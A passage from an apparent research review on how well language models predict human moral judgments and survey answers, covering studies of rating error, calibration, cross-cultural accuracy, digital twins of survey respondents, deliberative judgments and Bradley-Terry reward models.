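Dillion and colleagues randomly split their human raters into two halves 1,000 times to measure how much the average ratings of two groups of people differ. The halves differed by an average of 0.23 points per scenario, which gives a standard for judging the models. Testing whether a model's average absolute error is greater than zero does not provide such a standard, because absolute errors can't cancel out and even a second group of people would fail the test.

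Over all 144 scenarios, the models' mean squared errors were 0.57 for Qwen, 1.00 for GPT-5, 1.37 for GPT-4o mini and 1.92 for GPT-3.5. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the models were off by about 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 points on average. Even the best model's error was therefore between two and three times the difference between two halves of the human sample. GPT-5 had the highest correlation (0.97) but a larger error than Qwen, so the ranking of the models depends on whether they are scored by correlation or by error.

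Dillion and colleagues also report that the three newer models rated scenarios neither too high nor too low on average, and suggest that newer models may no longer have the bias that Grizzard found. Their test cannot show this, because if a model rates good actions too high and bad actions too low, the errors cancel out in the average.

### Asking for the spread of answers

Besides the average rating, an assistant may need to know whether nearly everyone would approve of an action or only slightly more than half. To get a distribution by emulation, researchers usually ask a model the same question many times, which they call repeated sampling. The answers vary because a language model picks each word partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. But there is no reason to expect the share of answers expressing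 each view to match the share of people who hold it. If a model assigns a probability of 95 percent to answering "−4", then about 95 percent of its answers will be −4, even if people are evenly divided.

GPT-4o mini's ratings can vary far less than people's. People's ratings of the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.93 points, compared with 0.07 for GPT-4o mini's ten ratings.

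Dillion and colleagues compared repeated sampling, in which the model answers 500 times per scenario, with estimation, in which it states what share of people would choose each rating. They also asked the model for only the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings and used these to construct a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. Finally, they averaged the two kinds of estimate.

Repeated sampling was among the weakest methods for all four models, but the best method varied by model. GPT-5 did best when it stated the shares directly or when the researchers combined these with the bell curve. GPT-3.5 was poor at stating shares and did better with a mean and standard deviation. Qwen gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and when the researchers compared all the methods on the same scenarios, repeated sampling beat some of the others on one of three measures of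 fit. Models seem to differ in how well they can state a whole distribution, so a model that fails when asked one way may still have the information.

The same pattern appeared in answers to 36 questions on family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which covered 32 countries. These data came out after the two tested models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, had finished training. Repeated sampling gave the worst fit for both models. This agrees with Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that models trained as assistants estimate people's answers better than they emulate them. Predicting individual respondents was much harder. When Llama was given a person's demographic profile and asked to answer as that person, its answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.28.

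### Whether models know when they are wrong

An assistant that sometimes predicts people's judgments wrongly could still be safe to use if it recognized which predictions were doubtful and asked. Dillion and colleagues tested models on two kinds of recognition and found them much better at one than the other.

The models were fairly good at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's confusion ratings. Its estimates of how much people's moral ratings would vary correlated at about 0.5 with the actual variation.

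The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. GPT-5's confidence in a rating had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the rating's distance from the human average. GPT-4o mini was slightly more confident when its ratings were further off. Only GPT-3.5, the weakest predictor of the four, was somewhat more confident when its ratings were closer.

The wording of the question may explain part of this. For the moral scenarios, the researchers asked each model for its confidence in its own moral rating, and a model could report high confidence that an action is wrong while predicting that most people would disagree. On the family survey, they asked for confidence in an estimate of the human average, which is closer to what an assistant would need. Llama's confidence gave some indication of its accuracy there, with a correlation of −0.22 between confidence and error across countries and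 questions, but GPT-4.1's gave almost none. An assistant could reasonably use a model's estimate of disagreement to decide when to check with someone, but it should not skip the check because the model's reported confidence is high.

### Real dilemmas and the loss of consensus

The scenarios so far are mostly single sentences written by psychologists. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) used dilemmas that people had described at length on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, someone with two children can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but would rather not. Commenters give a verdict and explain it. The researchers began with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024.

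Because models train on a lot of Reddit text, Russo and colleagues tried to reduce contamination. They had GPT-4o mini retell each story without the forum's typical phrasing, then asked it three times whether the result still looked like a post from that forum. They kept only the 7.2 percent of stories that it never flagged, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts. This removes the most obvious cues, but the original stories may still be in a model's training data, and such strict selection may favor unusual dilemmas.

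The researchers then compared the share of commenters who found the behavior acceptable with the share of a model's answers that rated it acceptable. For the best single models, all from OpenAI, the two shares differed by 25 percentage points on average. Pooling the answers of several different models reduced the difference to 22 points. The difference was small when at least 90 percent of commenters agreed, and grew as agreement fell. Where commenters were almost evenly divided, it was about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the pool.

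Some of that decline follows from how the models answered. Russo and colleagues report that the models often settled on one dominant verdict. A model that always sided with the majority would be off by 5 points when 95 percent of people agree and by 45 points when 55 percent agree. The models did somewhat better than this on divided cases. Because the researchers used repeated sampling, their results may understate how accurately the models could have estimated the share of people behind each verdict if asked for it directly.

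Russo and colleagues improved the fit by giving the model information about people's values. They extracted the values that people appealed to in their explanations, such as honesty or care, and calculated how common each was for each type of dilemma. Before every answer, they gave the model a few values drawn at random according to those frequencies. The average difference fell from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 further dilemmas that they had not used to build the list of values. The model was told what people care about but not their verdicts, so it was roughly in the position of an assistant that knows a person's values but not her view of the case at hand.

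However, the improvement on the most divided dilemmas (from 31 points to 5) is less impressive than it looks. If between 40 and 60 percent of people approve, a predictor that always answers 50 percent is off by at most 10 points, and by about 5 on average if the cases are evenly spread. Giving a model random values could therefore reduce its error on these dilemmas just by scattering its answers. But scattering would make the fit worse where people agree, so the smaller error over all the dilemmas suggests that the values carried some information.

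### Moral values outside the West

Most of the raters in these studies were American, and Reddit's users are largely Western too. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared models' estimates with the survey answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models were more accurate about Western societies than about others, and least accurate about the Middle East.

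*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in which participants rated statements about six areas of morality: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked several versions of GPT how the average person in each country would respond, and ran similar tests with models from Meta and Google. The models overestimated how strongly people care about morality overall in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also underestimated how much people in most countries care about equality and purity.

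Language was not the main cause of the difference. Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic and Urdu, and asked the models the questions in those languages, with the same result. The pattern also appeared with a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. The main survey ran online, so its respondents may be better educated and more connected than other people in their countries, although one might expect that to bring their answers closer to the models' predictions. Part of the difference could also come from how people in different countries use rating scales. If people somewhere tend to agree strongly with any statement, a model that doesn't account for this will appear to underestimate all their values.

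In the family survey that Dillion and colleagues used, the models' accuracy divided less clearly between Western and non-Western countries than in the larger study. GPT-4.1 was most accurate about the United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and Germany, and least accurate about Denmark, France, Greece, Taiwan and Japan. Llama was most accurate about India and South Africa. The survey asked about specific family matters and included no Middle Eastern country except Israel, so these results don't contradict the larger study. They do suggest that a model's accuracy on one kind of moral question in a country poorly predicts its accuracy on another.

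### When nobody points out what matters

All these tests describe a situation in a way that makes the moral issue easy to see. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations mostly test whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. The writer of a scenario does part of the judging by saying that someone "stole" or "lied", leaving out irrelevant details such as the weather, and ending with a question about what to do.

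*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested models without this help. Six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about moral scenarios, and other people then compared the answers in pairs. These comparisons measure the quality of moral reasoning rather than predictive accuracy, but part of the study is also relevant to prediction, because a model that misses the decisive fact in a case is unlikely to predict how people will judge it.

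The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published collections. Raters judged four of the six models better than the human respondents at identifying the morally relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five questions. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 scenarios from an unpublished database by removing morally loaded language and hiding the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

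In one of the new scenarios, which Kilov and colleagues print in full, Ethan inspects homes for a cat rescue. He visits a family with three thin children in threadbare clothes, who run up and try to hug him. Boxes and bags cover the floors. The text also includes details about recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's height. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The question is what he should do now. Many readers would want to know whether the children are all right, though it is easy to overlook them and answer as if the story were about cats.

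On these scenarios, three of the models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered, and the other three did about as well as people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results changed most between the two experiments. The researchers' estimates imply that raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 53 percent of the time in the first experiment and 41 percent in the second. Once the models had named some features, they were about as good as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

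The cause of the reversal is uncertain. Unlike the old scenarios, the new ones were absent from the training data and did not point out what was relevant, and either difference could explain the drop. The raters also came from different countries, mostly the United States and Canada in the first experiment and the United Kingdom in the second. Kilov and colleagues compared the models with the best human answer to each scenario, which they chose from several, so the models may compare more favorably with a typical person. Raters judged the professional philosophers in the second experiment to be no better than other people.

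### Quick ratings of short scenarios

Like the answers to ordinary opinion surveys, the human ratings in most of these studies are probably closer to snap judgments than to considered ones. The Reddit commenters had a whole story to think about and wrote down their reasons, but they didn't have to consider the other side. A model could match all of these averages and still mispredict what the same people would say after an hour's discussion, and its score wouldn't reflect that error.

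Short scenarios also leave out much of what people would reflect on. For example, ratings of a person's decision to pay off debts before buying food for their children varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.34 points. Some raters may have pictured hungry children, and others a parent with a full pantry who dislikes owing money. If so, they were assuming different facts rather than disagreeing about morality, and one more sentence of description might have brought their ratings closer together. A model that correctly predicted the spread would then have predicted how people fill in missing facts. An assistant would usually be dealing with a particular family, and would know, or could find out, whether there was food in the house.

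## Simulated survey respondents and tests on unseen questions

An assistant may also know a lot about the person whose judgment it has to predict, such as what she has said about her life or how she has answered other questions. Researchers measure how much this helps by building digital twins of real people and comparing the twins' answers with the people's own. Most of the questions in these studies are not moral ones, but the studies are good evidence of how well a model can use what a person has said to predict what she would say about something else.

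### How researchers build and score a twin

A digital twin is usually just a long prompt. Venkat, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, describe its four parts: an instruction to answer as a person's digital twin, a description of that person, the survey questions in a form the model can read, and a format for the answers. The description can include everything the person told the researchers or only a summary. Every twin uses the same model.

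Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant first talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script written by other sociologists and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered life stories, work, health, money and views on current issues, and participants' replies averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

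The researchers gave the model a person's transcript and up to four survey questions, and told it to answer exactly as that person would. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the option the person had picked. For comparison, they built twins from people's survey answers (leaving out the answers to be predicted), from the interview and survey together, from five demographic attributes, and from a short paragraph people had written about themselves. They dropped 27 survey questions that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words. Keeping them would have made the interview twins look 3 points more accurate.

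The original twins, which ran on GPT-4o, reached normalized accuracies of 83 percent with the interview, 82 percent with the survey and 86 percent with both. People still often quote these figures, but the twins in the latest version of the paper run on Claude Opus 5.5 and do better.

| What the twin was built from | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Claude Opus 5.5 | Normalized accuracy, Claude Opus 5.5 |
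|---|---|---|---|
| Own short paragraph | 56.2% | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 0.92 |

People gave the same answer as two weeks earlier on 79.5 percent of the questions. The newer model raised accuracy by about 4 points for every kind of twin, including those given only demographics, so twins given the interview stayed about 9 points ahead of those. This suggests that the newer model is better at predicting how Americans answer in general, but not much better at using what a particular person said. The prompts also changed between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

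Park and colleagues scored the twins against people's answers from the first session. Against answers from the second session, accuracy was about 2 points lower for the twins built with survey answers, 1 point lower for the interview twins and hardly any lower for the demographic twins. The survey twins were given other answers from the first session, so they may have reflected some of the person's passing mood as well as her lasting views.

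Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of human behavior, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### How well simple baselines do

Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3 percent of the time. Dividing that by people's consistency gives a normalized accuracy of about 0.75 without using any information about individuals. The twins' 0.92 is a real improvement, but it is less impressive compared with 0.75 than with zero. The interview twins closed half of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, and the twins with both sources closed two-thirds of it. The demographic twins barely improved on the most common answer. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that no model could beat their lookup table on American questions.

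A standard statistical method did as well as the best twins. Park and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each answer from a person's demographics and other survey answers, and the trees were right 72.6 percent of the time. Trained on only 200 people, they still reached 69.8 percent, about the same as the interview twins. A smaller language model trained on other participants' answers did best, at 75.2 percent. The same model trained with only demographics reached 62.2 percent, so most of its advantage came from knowing about the individual beyond demographics.

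These methods all need other people's answers to the same question. No such answers exist for a case that no one has judged, so an assistant could not use the trees or the most common answer there. That counts in favor of the twins, which were not trained on the study's answers. However, the General Social Survey has been running since 1972, and a language model's training data probably includes a great deal about its results. Some of the twins' accuracy may therefore come from other people's answers too.

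An old survey can predict the spread of opinion in a population better than any simulated twin. Across 132 questions, the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey differed from participants' answers by an average of 7 percentage points, measured as the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. The best twins were off by almost 11 points.

The gains were smaller in the Netherlands. For *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a panel that surveys the same households every year. They built twins of 500 people from answers given before 2023 and had the twins predict the same people's answers to different questionnaires in 2023. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of the answers with no personal information, 50.7 percent with background facts such as age, income and household, and 53.1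 percent with a profile of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 53.6 percent. The twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns of answers, and worst for people who answered unusually.

### Where personal information helps

Park and colleagues found that a transcript stated the person's answer to about one survey question in ten, even after they had removed the duplicates, and stated or implied the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions having been on disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. When the transcript neither stated nor implied the answer, the interview twins were still about 5 points more accurate than the demographic ones.

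In their interviews, people stated or implied the answers to 70 percent of the questions about facts and behavior, but only 24 percent of those about social and moral attitudes. The table gives the results for the 30 attitude questions, along with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two sets of answers match as often as they would by chance and 1 when they match perfectly.

| Predictor of social and moral attitudes | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
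|---|---|---|
| Twin built from demographics | 61% | 0.16 |
| Twin built from interview | 65% | 0.27 |
| Twin built from survey answers | 68% | 0.37 |
| Twin built from both | 69% | 0.40 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79% | 0.62 |

Two hours of someone's life story improved predictions of her moral attitudes by 4 points over demographics, while her answers to other questions improved them by 7. If the same holds for the judgments an assistant has to predict, a person's past verdicts would help it more than her biography.

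But some of those other questions were very close to the target question. A twin predicting whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong was given that person's answer about sex between teenagers. In an earlier test on 100 people with GPT-4o, the researchers also withheld all the other questions in the same block of the survey. Accuracy fell from 64.3 to 60.2 percent, and the survey twins lost roughly half of their lead over the demographic twins. So a twin's accuracy on an unseen question depends heavily on how close it is to questions the person has already answered.

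The economic games were further from anything in the interviews or surveys, and personal information did not improve the predictions. In one game, the dictator game, a participant decides how to split five dollars with a stranger who has no say. On a scale where the largest possible error is 1, twins given both the interview and the survey were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions two weeks apart. Within a single game, the twins' choices correlated with people's at about 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices in the two sessions.

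No participant had told the interviewer how she would play, and the transcripts gave a basis for inferring it in only about 5 percent of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act on this when money or reputation is at stake. That is a problem for an assistant that relies on its user's stated values. For example, a business owner might praise generosity to customers and still not want to give a refund.

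The twins were better at estimating probabilities. For 200 participants, the researchers asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice. These probabilities were well calibrated, so answers given a 70 percent chance were right about 70 percent of the time. This is more encouraging than Dillion and colleagues' finding that GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings was almost unrelated to its accuracy. The two studies asked for different things, and an assistant would do better to ask for the probability of each verdict than for a general statement of confidence. But the calibration test covered only questions from a familiar survey, so it does not show that the probabilities would be well calibrated on a strange case.

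### Twins built from 500 answers

The largest public set of twins comes from Olivier Toubia and colleagues, whose Twin-2K-500 dataset (2025) lets other researchers test twins without interviewing anyone. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), it covers 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions over four rounds, including personality tests, reasoning problems, economic choices, classic experiments on biases in judgment, and 40 questions about prices. According to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026), 88 of the questions, from 17 tasks, are set aside for testing, and the twins are built from the rest. On the 88 test questions, the original twins had the accuracy of about 72 percent mentioned earlier.

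Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues then put the twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. In studies of this kind, accuracy usually gives partial credit. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale is off by one step out of a possible six, and scores 0.83. Kinzinger and Hartmann report the results:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and answers chosen at random | 0.629 |
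| Nothing | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 |

The full twins beat random answers by 12 points, but more than 10 of those points came from what the model expected of people in general. Twins given several hundred of a person's answers did almost no better than twins given only 14 demographic facts, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. The correlation of about 0.20 mentioned earlier comes from these studies, and it means the twins accounted for about 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

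Newer models have not obviously changed this. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from the same dataset with six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and got accuracies of 67.8 to 72.0 percent on the 17 original tasks. Most of the correlations on single questions were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks the correlations were no better than those from random answers. Presenting the information differently helps a little. When Ye and colleagues had a model sort each person's answers into a profile of her background, decision-making style and preferences, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.3 points over the raw answers, with most of the gain on questions about prices.

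Kinzinger and Hartmann got much higher correlations from twins of 500 people in a long-running German household panel. Their most accurate twins were 78.8 percent accurate, and the highest correlation was 0.59. The German test questions came from the same survey as the answers the researchers gave the twins, while Peng and colleagues ran new studies on other subjects. That is a likelier reason for the difference than the amount of information, since both the German and American twins had up to several hundred answers to draw on.

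That would also explain much of the disagreement between Peng's results and those of Park and colleagues, whose twins did benefit from personal information. Park's team repeated one of Peng's checks, comparing each twin with the person it simulated and with a twin given no information. Twins given only demographics agreed with the uninformed twin on 75 percent of the survey questions and with the person on 61 percent. Twins given both the interview and the survey agreed with the uninformed twin on 64 percent and with the person on 73 percent. On the economic games, which were as remote from the twins' information as many of Peng's studies, personal information didn't help Park's twins either. But the two teams used different models and scores, and no one seems to have varied the distance between old and new questions while keeping everything else the same.

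### Accurate about people, ignorant of the person

A twin can be over 70 percent accurate and still capture little of what sets a person apart. Suppose ten people answer a question on a seven-point scale. One answers 3, two answer 4, four answer 5, two answer 6 and one answers 7. A predictor that gives 5 for all of them is off by 0.8 points on average, so with partial credit its accuracy is 87 percent, although it can't tell any two of them apart. A second predictor always guesses one point too low. Its guesses correlate perfectly with people's answers, so it captures every difference between them, but its accuracy is only 83 percent.

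The more alike people's answers are, the more accurate a predictor can be without information about the individual, and a twin that stays near the typical answer can be more accurate than one that departs from it to reflect the individual. Twins' answers do tend to cluster near the middle. Even the best twins of Park and colleagues had only 87 percent of the spread in people's answers, and the demographic twins had 70 percent.

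Correlations can mislead in the same way if researchers calculate them within one person. On the personality test, Park's study found a correlation of 0.83 between a person's five trait scores and those of their interview twin. But most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin can match the general pattern without any information about the individual. The demographic twins' correlation was 0.73. When the researchers instead took one trait at a time and tested whether, for example, more agreeable people had more agreeable twins, the interview twins' correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.86 when people retook the test themselves. Zhang and Ma also found much higher correlations within people than across them.

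For an assistant, correlation across people matters most where people disagree. If nearly everyone would want the French customer to get an answer in French, a model can predict that the owner of the business probably would too, without knowing anything about her. But the typical answer helps little when owners are divided, and the assistant then needs relevant information about this owner.

### Results that no model could have read

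All these tests withhold a person's answers, but the questions are often old. Researchers have used unpublished experiments and newly invented tasks to test whether models can predict answers they could not have learned from.

In the best-known test with unpublished experiments, from 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments in the United States. Participants in each experiment had read different messages or descriptions before answering. GPT-4's predictions of how much each text changed the average answer correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was 0.90 for the experiments that had not been published and so could not have been in the training data, so memory of published results cannot explain the model's success. The study has since appeared in *Nature*.

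These studies predicted the difference between two group averages, not one person's verdict. The size of the predicted effects is also unreliable. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the effects among twins with both interview and survey data correlated with the human effects at 0.92, although with so few experiments the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.99. But the effects were typically about five times too large, and about eight times too large among demographic twins.

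One of the five experiments repeated a study that had found people more willing to harm a stranger for money if he is described impersonally. Park's participants showed no clear difference, and neither did the twins given the interview, but the demographic twins did. They might have been reproducing the published finding or exaggerating a small difference, as they did elsewhere. A separate replication found the effect, so the result for Park's participants may have been due to chance or to who took part.

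Games are useful for testing predictions on new cases because researchers can invent thousands of them by changing the rules and payoffs. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) includes human choices from a set of older two-player games that show why prediction is difficult even when a new game resembles a known one. In one game, player A can take 750 points and leave B with nothing, or let B decide. B can then give both players 400, or give A 750 and still get 400. When B decided, 94 percent gave A the 750. Another game was identical except that B got 375 instead of 400 for giving A 750, and only 39 percent did so. A model that predicted similar choices in these two games would have been badly wrong.

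Manning and Horton gave language models instructions based on theories of how people reason in games, chose among these instructions using human data from a few known games, and then tested the resulting agents on 1,500 new games drawn at random from a population of more than 800,000. On average, the agents predicted people's first choices better than game-theoretic equilibria, a standard behavioral model, or the same kind of language model without the instructions. This is strong evidence that a model can generalize from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, since neither the games nor the results existed beforehand. It also suggests that a good theory of how people decide, checked against a few known cases, may improve predictions more than a description of the person does. Games are simpler than moral cases, though, because the payoffs cover everything at stake and players don't have to notice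 which facts matter.

AI systems, including general models, seem able to predict fairly well how whole populations will answer new survey questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a simulation system small enough to run on a laptop with Claude Opus 5.5, a general model. On opinion surveys of the kinds the small system had been trained on, each put about 6 percent of answers in the wrong place. On new questions, the small system misplaced 4.7 percent and Claude Opus 5.5, which had seen a few examples, misplaced 3.3 percent. The two sets of questions differ, so the lower errors on the second do not mean that new questions are easier. As with individuals, a simple baseline came close. On another set of held-out questions, the small system misplaced 4.5 percent of answers, while using the national figure alone misplaced 5.6 percent.

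Another approach is to train a model on human behavior in general and hope that what it learns carries over to new cases. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur (2025). According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, the training improved its predictions of people's choices, both for new participants and on new tasks. But Schröder and colleagues found that the training made no visible difference on reworded moral scenarios. In a 2026 follow-up with a larger collection of experiments, Binz and colleagues found that training a language model to be an assistant makes it match human behavior less closely. Telling such an assistant to answer as a particular person did not improve its predictions of individuals, which fits Grief-Albert and colleagues' results on emulation.

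### What was new, and to whom

The tests differ in what was new to the model and in what was new to the people who answered.

| Test | New to the model | New to the people answering |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions, Park and colleagues | Each person's answers, but not the questions or how Americans usually answer them | Mostly not, since many concern their own lives or old public debates |
| Later answers, Jia and colleagues | Each person's answers in later years | Mostly not, since the panel repeats these questions |
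| Peng's 19 studies | Each person's answers to the new studies | Often the tasks, less often the subjects |
| Hewitt's unpublished experiments | The results | Often the texts they read, less often the subjects |
| Random games, Manning and Horton | The games and the results | The games |

The games come closest to a case that nobody has judged before, but the researchers predicted the choices of groups rather than individuals. The tests of individuals mostly used questions on which people may have had opinions for years. None of the tests involved a case that someone had failed to foresee when writing an instruction.

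These studies also did not collect judgments made after reflection. Park's participants typically took 55 minutes to give about 250 answers across a set of questionnaires and tasks, or around 13 seconds per answer. They had talked about their lives for two hours beforehand, but no one had given them new information or arguments about the survey questions. The players in the random games were making their first choice in a game they had just seen.

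This affects how to interpret the twins' mistakes, because many of them come from answering more reasonably than people do. Zhang and Ma gave twins a well-known problem about a vaccine, which tests whether people prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action. About 45 percent of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the twins did, depending on the model. Scored against people's recorded answers, the twins were wrong about a large minority. Some of those people might accept the vaccine after an hour's thought and a conversation with a doctor, in which case their twins would have been right about their considered judgment. Others might still refuse it, with better reasons. Since nobody asked them again after they had thought about it, we can't tell from the scores whether a model was wrong about people or had predicted what they would conclude on reflection.

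## Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

To tell whether a model has predicted what people conclude on reflection, researchers need a quick answer and a slower one from the same person to the same question. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected such answers and tested whether algorithms could predict the slow ones. They were mainly concerned that judgments requiring hours of research are too expensive to collect by the million, whereas quick reactions are cheap, and websites already hold vast numbers of them as clicks and likes. The organization Ought, which ran the study with the University of Oxford, describes quick judgments as noisy labels on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*. A model would learn mostly from these, with a smaller number of slow judgments to correct it.

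### Fifteen seconds or four minutes

Volunteers did two tasks. In one, they estimated whether a quantity was below some number (for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms) without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. They answered with a probability between 0 and 1.

On the estimation questions, people had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another 60 to change it, and then another 180. For fact-checking, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Final answers therefore took at most about four minutes for estimation and eight for fact-checking. People could also finish early, and some "slow" answers took half a minute or less. The fact-checking answers come closer to considered judgments, because people making estimates got no new information.

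The algorithms had to predict the probability each person would end up with, whether or not it was a good answer. If h is that probability and ĥ is the prediction, the error is the average squared difference over the N answers held back for testing:

error = (1/N) × Σ (h − ĥ)²

Predicting 0.6 for someone who ends up at 0.9 adds 0.09 to the sum. The researchers also hid many of the slow answers used for training, leaving as few as 3 percent, to imitate a project that could collect only a few.

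| Method | Estimation, all slow answers | Estimation, 3% of slow answers | Fact-checking, all slow answers | Fact-checking, 3% of slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Pool everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Find patterns across people and questions, as film recommenders do | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |

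The best predictions were only modestly better than always answering 50 percent. The root-mean-square error fell from 37 percentage points to 31 on estimation and from 37 to 35 on fact-checking. More encouragingly, hiding 97 percent of the slow answers reduced the improvement by only about a third, which suggests that quick answers can replace many slow ones. But this may have worked so well because the quick and slow answers hardly differed.

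The pooling method ignores both the wording of the question and the identity of the person answering. Like Park and colleagues' decision trees, it cannot make predictions about a case that no one has judged, as Evans and colleagues point out. Evans and colleagues also removed most of the quick answers that people in the test had given to the same questions. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well someone's first reaction predicts their own later verdict. The raw data, which are more useful for this, show that many people started at 50 percent and grew more confident in either direction, and that those who started confident were less likely to change their answer.

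### Why the dataset fell short

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was poorly suited to testing algorithms, for three reasons. Extra time changed people's answers less than the researchers had hoped. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, since half of the volunteers answered five questions or fewer. And the algorithms could not use the text of the questions, because the language models of the time overfitted when trained on fewer than 2,500 questions per task, meaning that they fitted those examples but learned nothing that applied to new ones.

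Language models have since removed the last of these obstacles. Current models have learned enough from other text to estimate a whale's weight before seeing any of the study's data. Evans and colleagues calculated roughly how much such knowledge would help, using a hypothetical predictor given the truth or falsity of each statement. It guessed the average probability people assign to true statements or to false ones. Its error would have been 0.111 on estimation and 0.112 on fact-checking. This is lower than the error of every real method on fact-checking, but on estimation, pooling people's answers did better.

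Better models cannot solve the other two problems, which come from the human answers. If people barely change their minds in four minutes, researchers can't use their answers to test whether a model predicts changes of mind. Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that reward more research, more answers from each person, and questions that are not about objective facts. They tried one such question, asking researchers how useful a machine learning paper would be for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Questions of this kind matter for moral judgments because a model can predict people's answers about whales well by knowing about whales, but it has no reference book for what a business owner would want done for a French customer.

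### Reward models

AI developers have collected quick judgments on a much larger scale by having people compare AI answers. They train reward models on these comparisons, then train an assistant to give answers that a reward model scores highly. This makes reward models the most widely used predictors of human approval.

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The standard formula for turning two scores into a prediction comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

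P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A lead of one point raises it to 73 percent, and a lead of three points to 95 percent. In training, the model's penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

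Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to all of them would not change any prediction. A reward model trained this way can rank a bilingual reply to the French customer above a reply in English, but the scores do not measure whether the owner would approve of either.

The formula also cannot distinguish indifference from conflict. If 60 of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting lead is 0.41 points, whether all 100 barely care or 60 are firmly for A and 40 firmly against. Firm disagreement seems to be common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which several people rated the helpfulness of the same answer from 0 to 4. For 43 percent of the answers, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. In a second dataset, people took opposite sides in 46 percent of the comparisons.

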